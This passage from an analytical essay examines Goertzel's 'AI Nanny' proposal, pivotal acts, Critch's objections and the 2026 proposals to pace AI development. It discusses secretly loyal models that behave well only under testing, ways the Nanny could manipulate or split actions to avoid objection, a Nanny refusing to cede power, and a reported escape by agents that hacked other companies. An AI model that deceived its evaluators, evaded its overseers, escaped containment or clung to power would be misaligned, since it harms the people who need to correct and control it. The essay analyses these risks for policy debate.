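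The builders might also secretly instruct the Nanny to obey only them. Goertzel replies that they would be afraid to, because people who suspected them of this might capture and torture them for the password. This is a poor deterrent because it would work only until the Nanny was switched on, after which the builders would command the world's robots. It would also endanger honest builders, who would find it hard to prove that there was no password.

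Goertzel's better answer is to have an open, international and democratic community develop the Nanny. That would help most if the Nanny's goals were written in code that outsiders could read. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) consider trained models in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They argue that AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, which would remove the need for many people to cooperate that has so far been an obstacle to seizing a country. One of their main concerns is secret loyalty, in which a model appears to serve everyone but actually serves a small group. Such a model may pass this loyalty on to later models it helps build.

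Publishing the code of a trained model would not expose a secret loyalty. Outsiders would also have to inspect how the developers trained it and test how it behaves, and the model might behave well only during the tests. Davidson and colleagues recommend independent audits and sharing access to the most powerful capabilities among several parties, so that no small group can monopolise them. A Nanny could undergo audits, but Goertzel's plan depends on concentrating those capabilities in one machine.

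### Consent without a vote

Instead of elections, Goertzel relies on the Nanny being inhibited from doing things that a strong majority would reject if they knew about them. He does not say how large a strong majority is. If it means two-thirds, the Nanny could do something that 5 billion of the world's 8 billion people opposed.

Minorities would have no protection. Suppose a religious community of a few million people refused to have cameras in their homes. The Nanny would have a reason to install the cameras by force, and the inhibition would not apply unless most of the world also objected. Many constitutions give individuals rights against the majority to prevent this, but Goertzel's list contains no rights.

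In the LessWrong thread that Althaus started, the commenter jimrandomh found more loopholes. He argued that whether people object to an action depends more on how it is presented than on the action itself, and the Nanny could manipulate the presentation. It could also split a highly objectionable action into innocent-looking parts. To close down a branch of biology, for example, it might first require licences for a few instruments, then raise laboratory safety standards, and later delay the publication of results. Other actions might be too complex for people to understand, so nobody would object even after hearing about them. People might also come to trust the Nanny so much that they objected to nothing.

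Better wording could close some of these gaps by requiring the Nanny to judge each step on the result of the whole plan, and to imagine a public that had heard the best arguments against it. But the Nanny would still make the prediction itself, and it could influence what people read and hear. A government can learn from an election that it has misjudged the public, but the Nanny couldn't learn this from its own forecast. Goertzel also doesn't require the Nanny to announce what it does, so people might never find out that it had misjudged them.

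On a generous reading, the inhibition could end the Nanny's rule early, because if a strong majority wanted it gone, staying in power would be an action whose result they opposed. But Goertzel also wants the Nanny to stay more powerful than any human for 200 years, and he does not say which goal should take priority.

### The handover

Goertzel compares the Nanny to a human nanny, who watches over children while they grow up and then leaves them in charge of themselves. But the AI Nanny must cede control to a more intelligent AI, so people would not necessarily get their power back. They would gain time to work out what that AI should be like, and Goertzel hopes it would let everyone choose between staying human and becoming something more.

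Richard Kennaway, another commenter in the thread, doubted that the Nanny would leave, because governments tend to keep powers they adopt for an emergency. His example was the British income tax, which Sir Robert Peel introduced as a temporary measure in 1842. It still expires every year, and Parliament renews it each time. Parliament did, however, abolish an earlier income tax, introduced to pay for Britain's wars with France, against the government's wishes in 1816. It could do so because the government needed its consent to continue the tax, whereas the Nanny would not need anyone's consent to continue.

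The handover also conflicts with the Nanny's duty to block threatening technology. jimrandomh pointed out that a better AI would be a threatening technology, and that people could not prepare it to take over without research and prototypes. Carl Shulman suggested in reply that the ban should probably cover only "unauthorized/unsupervised" advances. This removes the contradiction, but the Nanny would then have to authorize work on its own replacement. A cautious Nanny might refuse every request, even if it had no desire to keep power, because each prototype carried some risk and waiting another year seemed safer.

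A firm deadline would stop the Nanny from refusing to give up power, but it could make the Nanny give it up too soon. Goertzel's 200-year limit doesn't require the successor to be safe, so a Nanny that took the duty literally might hand the world to a dangerous machine because time had run out. He also doesn't say who would decide whether to relaunch the Nanny instead, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for ceding control. By then, about eight generations would have passed, and nobody alive would have any experience of running the world without a Nanny.

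Goertzel replies that if people solved the problem early, the rest of the wait would be pleasant. This might satisfy someone who cares only about welfare, but the emergency that was meant to justify the Nanny's rule would already be over.

Goertzel's "Oops" in response to a fatal flaw noticed too late is harder to excuse. The main reason for having a Nanny is to give people time to understand superhuman AI before they risk an irreversible mistake with it. But switching on the Nanny would itself be an irreversible decision about a superhuman AI, and people would have to make it before they had that understanding.

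### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should ever hand important decisions to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that executives at other companies were resisting a view common inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society and Sam Altman of OpenAI against a loss of "agency and control".

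Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as saying society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. The Straits Times noted that he did not address his earlier remarks on the subject. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements.

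These executives were not discussing Goertzel's proposal, but Amodei's principle would rule it out, since a Nanny gives people security by limiting their self-determination. But it is less clear that anyone has a better plan. Mowshowitz argues that most AI companies know people do not want AI to take charge, but have no good way of avoiding it. He thinks every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

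The computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed a middle course, in which people stay in control while well-behaved AIs monitor the others and keep them too weak to endanger the world. AI would do much of the Nanny's policing without being the ruler. But Mowshowitz says the scheme would also need a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or impose one.

Castro distinguishes between letting machines govern people and letting them take over more of people's work and decisions. A Nanny would clearly govern people, but a society could also reach that point gradually. A government might use AI to look for dangerous research, then to recommend raids, and eventually to order them, without ever deciding to install a Nanny. In his 2015 article, Goertzel similarly thought that a kind of Nanny might emerge "semi-spontaneously" from AI-powered sousveillance, in which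 ordinary people do the watching, as various groups pursued their own aims. A Nanny that arose this way might have no duty to step down, because nobody would have designed it.

### Goertzel's later position

In the 2015 article, Goertzel defends the Nanny but mostly argues for developing AGI in the open. He objects to Bostrom's suggestion that the United Nations might sponsor a tightly controlled project, perhaps with only one scientist. He had lived in the Washington area for nine years and worked with government agencies, and he found it extremely hard to imagine a consortium of them carrying this out. He feared that the attempt could end as terribly as some attempts to put Marx's ideas into practice. He also quotes the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who called restricting AGI to a chosen few "the highway to tyranny" and asked who would control the few, a question that could also be asked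 about the people who install a Nanny.

Goertzel prefers the philosopher Max More's proactionary principle, under which people should protect the freedom to experiment and weigh the harm from restrictions as well as from accidents. He also doubts that advanced AIs will keep the goals people give them, and says intelligence will open up new routes of development however much people try to close them off. This is awkward for a plan that needs fixed goals for 200 years, though his doubts are strongest about systems vastly more intelligent than people, which the Nanny would not be. His 2015 version of the Nanny also sounds less restrictive than the original. It would protect people while increasingly advanced AGI emerged "in a relatively measured way", and he no longer mentions two centuries.

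Ten years later, Goertzel put even more weight on decentralisation. In his October 2025 essay *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, he says that halting AGI is nearly impossible and that regulation may give control to "a small elite". He wants thousands or millions of people to contribute to AGI and govern it, and he does not mention a Nanny. When Shapira asked whether he would turn up an imaginary dial to double the speed of all AI research, he said he would, partly because he expected his own group to reach AGI first.

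He also told Shapira that the greatest danger will come between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when people will try to use systems about as smart as themselves, or slightly smarter, for their own ends. A Nanny would keep the world in that period, possibly for 200 years. In 2011 Goertzel could have replied that the Nanny would make the period safe by keeping order. In 2026 he saw only two realistic options, either many groups around the world with their own AGIs or Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin with one each.

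In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Goertzel (2026) criticises Amodei's call for the leading companies to slow down as a mixture of sincere worry, self-interest and elitism. The essay also complicates his old reply that "power corrupts" is a fact about human psychology. He now says that grandiosity and self-protection can overtake any system under the wrong pressures, including "human-plus-AI collectives", and that getting AGI into the right hands is not the main lesson. He thinks the usual cause is a struggle over limited resources, which a Nanny without rivals might escape. He does not renounce the Nanny, but it is hard to see whom he would now trust to install one.

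## Is the AI Nanny a pivotal act, and are there other ways to buy time?

Much of the danger in Goertzel's plan comes from how much the Nanny has to do. If an AI could stop others from building dangerous AI by doing one thing and then shutting down, nobody would have to live under it for 200 years. Yudkowsky came to think that the first group with a safe AGI would have to use it this way, in what he calls a pivotal act.

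Yudkowsky originally defined a pivotal act as one that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. Researchers now mostly use the term for an action that decisively secures a good future or makes one far more likely. The definition is deliberately strict, because otherwise people could call almost any useful work pivotal. An AI that proved theorems would advance mathematics, which might help safety research, but rival AI projects would continue as before. Yudkowsky compares AI development to dealing from a pack of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, some good and some disastrous. Dealing 1 per cent more slowly would not be pivotal, but raising the share of good aces from 10 to 90 per cent would be.

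Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that somebody must carry out such an act. GPUs, the chips used to train AI, are everywhere, and algorithms keep improving. He expects that two years after the leading group can destroy the world with AI, five other groups will be able to as well. Building only a weak, harmless AI wouldn't solve this, because a less careful group would later build a stronger one. So while the leader has few or no rivals, it must use its AI to stop other groups from building AI that could destroy the world. His usual example is an AI that builds microscopic machines to burn every GPU in the world. He doesn't recommend doing this, but uses it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the AI would need to be.

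Deploying a working AI Nanny would be a pivotal act, because it would stop every rival project. But Yudkowsky usually has in mind a limited AI that carries out one large task. Such an AI differs from the Nanny in most other respects.

| | AI Nanny | Pivotal act by a limited AI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Buy time to understand superintelligence, block other dangerous technology, end disease and scarcity | Stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world |
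| Length of action | Up to 200 years, perhaps renewable | As long as the task takes |
| Breadth of power | Surveillance, robots and much of the economy, worldwide | Whatever the task requires, possibly including nanotechnology |
| Intelligence needed | As far above humans as humans are above apes | Enough to do something people cannot work out how to do |
| Who decides | One party acting alone or the most powerful governments, and afterwards mostly the Nanny | Usually the first group with powerful AI |
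| How it ends | The Nanny cedes control to a more intelligent AI | The AI finishes its task and people decide what comes next |

Both plans aim to buy time, but a pivotal act need not slow the world down. Another of Yudkowsky's examples is an AI that scans the brains of 50 researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. They could do 200 years of thinking in about a week. Experiments on real machines would still take as long as before, and the researchers might not solve the problem, but safety research could gain on rival projects without anybody governing them.

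### Would a narrower task be safer?

A narrower task requires less knowledge of human values. An AI that burned GPUs would have to avoid killing people or damaging their other property, but unlike the Nanny, it wouldn't have to decide whether a dying patient had chosen freely or whether most of humanity would object to a new housing policy.

The machine would still have to be very capable. Yudkowsky says "there are no pivotal weak acts". If a weak AI could perform such an act, he argues, people could probably do it already. And a machine that can build microscopic robots for one purpose can build them for others, just as a program that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. To find every GPU, it would also have to enter hospitals, homes and military bases, where its designers could not have rehearsed every situation. He compares running such an AI to running a nuclear reactor, which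 stays safe only while its safety features keep working. He thinks the problem is so hard that he would accept an AI with just under a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

The effects of a single act may also be temporary. If an AI burned every GPU and then shut down, companies could make new ones, and the danger would return within a few years. The AI could destroy the chip factories too, but people could rebuild them. To prevent this, somebody would have to watch for it and be ready to act again. If people did this, they would need the sort of institution that Goertzel thought could not keep up. If the AI did it, it would have to keep running permanently, with much of the Nanny's surveillance.

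A one-off act is therefore safer than a Nanny only if a few years are enough, or if people use that time to set up lasting controls of their own. Goertzel's plan avoids the gap between one act and the next, but a mistake in the Nanny's goals could do harm for two centuries.

### Other AI guardians

An AI could also run permanently but do nothing except prevent dangerous AI. The physicist Max Tegmark describes such a "gatekeeper" in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). It would interfere only as much as needed to stop anyone from creating another superintelligence, so people would still have to deal with disease and poverty themselves. This removes several of the Nanny's most troublesome duties. But the gatekeeper is itself superintelligent and permanent, so its designers would have to solve the problem that Goertzel wanted to postpone.

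Around 2001, Yudkowsky had imagined a "Sysop" scenario, named after the system operator of a computer network, in which a superintelligence would control the physical world much as an operating system controls a computer. It would prevent people from violating one another's rights but otherwise leave them free. Goertzel's Nanny resembles the Sysop, but it would be less intelligent and hold power only for a limited time.

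The Nanny would also create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be a dictator or a democratic world government. A pivotal act need not create a singleton, because the AI could finish its task and leave the world's governments as they were. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, an excerpt from a book on human enhancement and AI, the historian Michael Bess (2020) asks whether a global hegemon would emerge if superintelligence developed slowly, and whether it would be benevolent. Bess leaves both questions open, whereas Goertzel hopes to settle them by design.

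Proposals for preventing dangerous AI everywhere fall into four broad groups:

- People ban AGI or otherwise prevent its use.
- The first powerful AI prevents anyone from creating others.
- Many AIs police one another, so that none can take over.
- People merge with AI or use it to enhance themselves.

The AI Nanny is a proposal for one dominant AI, like the gatekeeper, the Sysop and most pivotal acts. Goertzel later suggested that a Nanny could emerge from many groups' surveillance, which would be closer to a network of AIs. A more modest version is a worldwide police system that runs on narrow AI. It would be easier to control than a superhuman machine, but Chalmers's objection that a more intelligent rival may arrive first would apply to it even more strongly.

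### Critch's objection

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks that planning a pivotal act can do harm long before anyone can carry it out. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets every project continue, one will probably build an unsafe AGI. But he denies that the first group with a safe AGI should therefore shut the others down by force, through hacking, robots, media campaigns or threats.

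His main reason is that such a plan increases the danger it is meant to remove, because of its effect on everybody else. Suppose an AI company secretly plans to destroy its competitors' hardware. Employees leave and talk, and the competitors begin to fear for their property and even their physical safety. They now have more reason to finish first and less reason to spend time on safety. The company also has to hire people willing to attack others, and they may turn out to be reckless or come to distrust one another.

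Critch would rather have companies show alarming new capabilities to influential outsiders before AGI arrives, so that the outsiders help bring in regulation. He even thinks humanity should develop tools for destroying computer hardware in an emergency, such as devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, but he objects to AGI developers being the ones who plan to build them.

One commenter replied that people favour pivotal acts because they don't expect to persuade the United Nations or any similar body, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Critch (2022) answers part of this in a second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, which proposes that many states and companies each carry out part of the change. For example, some might design the pulse devices and others install them in their own territory, until the world had an "immune system" against rogue AI. He admits that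 this would be hard to co-ordinate but thinks it would be safer than one institution acting alone.

In the comments, Yudkowsky asked what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers, and who would control the force used against them. He said he talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such schemes are. This is a fair challenge, since spreading the work among many governments does not remove the coercion. But it might make the coercion easier to restrain, because each government could refuse to do its part.

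Other commenters doubted that the immune system could reliably recognise a rogue AI. If it reacted to weak evidence, it would destroy innocent people's computers, and if it waited for strong evidence, it might act too late. Engineers could keep updating it to recognise new kinds of AI, but then an attacker could tamper with the updates, and the Nanny would have the same problem.

Critch's objection applies fully, and perhaps even more strongly, to a Nanny that one party installs without asking the others, because rivals could lose their independence as well as their hardware. A treaty would remove much of the reason for fear, at least among the countries that signed and trusted it. But countries outside the treaty might hurry to build their own AI before the Nanny took charge, and members might do the same while still arguing about its goals.

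A treaty also wouldn't address Critch's other worry, that an AGI carrying out a huge intervention in the world might be deceptive or have the wrong goals. His second essay objects to relying on any single agent, such as a single AI system, for the whole change, and a Nanny would be such an agent no matter how many governments approved it.

### Delay by human institutions

Critch's preferred route is close to the one that Goertzel thought would fail. In 2026, people inside the AI companies began to ask for it. On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but the statement did not commit anyone to slowing down.

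A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Altman said this forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The dilemma is that a company may want everyone to slow down but fear losing its position if it slows down alone. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI supported the employees' aim and said it expected that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

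On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

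In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In November, he outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators inside the companies, and would limit the pace of development. It would also let the government block the training, internal use, or release of a dangerous model.

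The most specific limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. During that time a company could not use a much more capable new model to help develop later ones. The wait is meant to prevent the chain of self-improvement Good and Chalmers described from running without any human understanding or involvement.

The wait would not buy much time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Even if the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, the group's median forecast is that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These figures are very uncertain. But even a five-month delay would only slow the dealing a little in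 Yudkowsky's card game, and it is about a five-hundredth of the Nanny's 200 years.

Amodei's law would also bind only companies within reach of the United States. He supports talks with China and export controls on chips, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that America's lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than that lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. So far the two countries have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

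In early December the plan was still an outline for legislation and had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait itself. Lifland's group expects that continuing this as AI took over more of the research would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks.

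Limits on computing power could last much longer. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposed them in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He wants governments to cap the computing power anybody may use to train or run an AI system, and to enforce the cap partly through controls built into the chips. This could restrain any developer that depends on such chips, for as long as the governments that control their supply cooperate. It remains a proposal. Lifland's group favours a related limit on the computing power companies may use for AI research.

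### What the proposals mean for Goertzel's premises

Goertzel's first premise is that halting technology is impracticable. Amodei agrees in the case of AI, and calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland's group disagrees and wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, then negotiate with China. Nobody has tested which of them is right, because no government has attempted a long pause.

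But this premise isn't enough for Goertzel's argument, because people might be unable to halt technology in general and still be able to delay one dangerous part of it for long enough. The proposals of 2026 show that many people in the industry now want the means to do that, though the only binding delay with a definite length would last a few months. The main obstacle is still the one Goertzel warned about, that China would press ahead. The same obstacle applies to a Nanny created by treaty, because a country that refused to limit its chips would be unlikely to let an international AI run its robots.

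Goertzel's third premise is that people are losing the ability to monitor technology. For AI, this looks weaker than it did in 2012, when he and Pitt feared that a secret AGI project might leave no physical traces. The most powerful models of 2026 need huge numbers of specialised chips, which governments can count, and Anthropic has let independent evaluators work inside the company. The escape of OpenAI's agents shows that even a developer can lose track of its own systems, but closer inspection might reduce that risk.

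This advantage may not last. Yudkowsky expects that better algorithms will let groups with less and less computing power build dangerous AI. If the number of chips needed halved every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years, and inspectors could no longer find it by looking for enormous data centres. A cap on computing power would then have to become stricter every year, until it affected ordinary businesses and perhaps home computers. A cap would also not stop somebody from engineering a plague, which Goertzel meant the Nanny to prevent.
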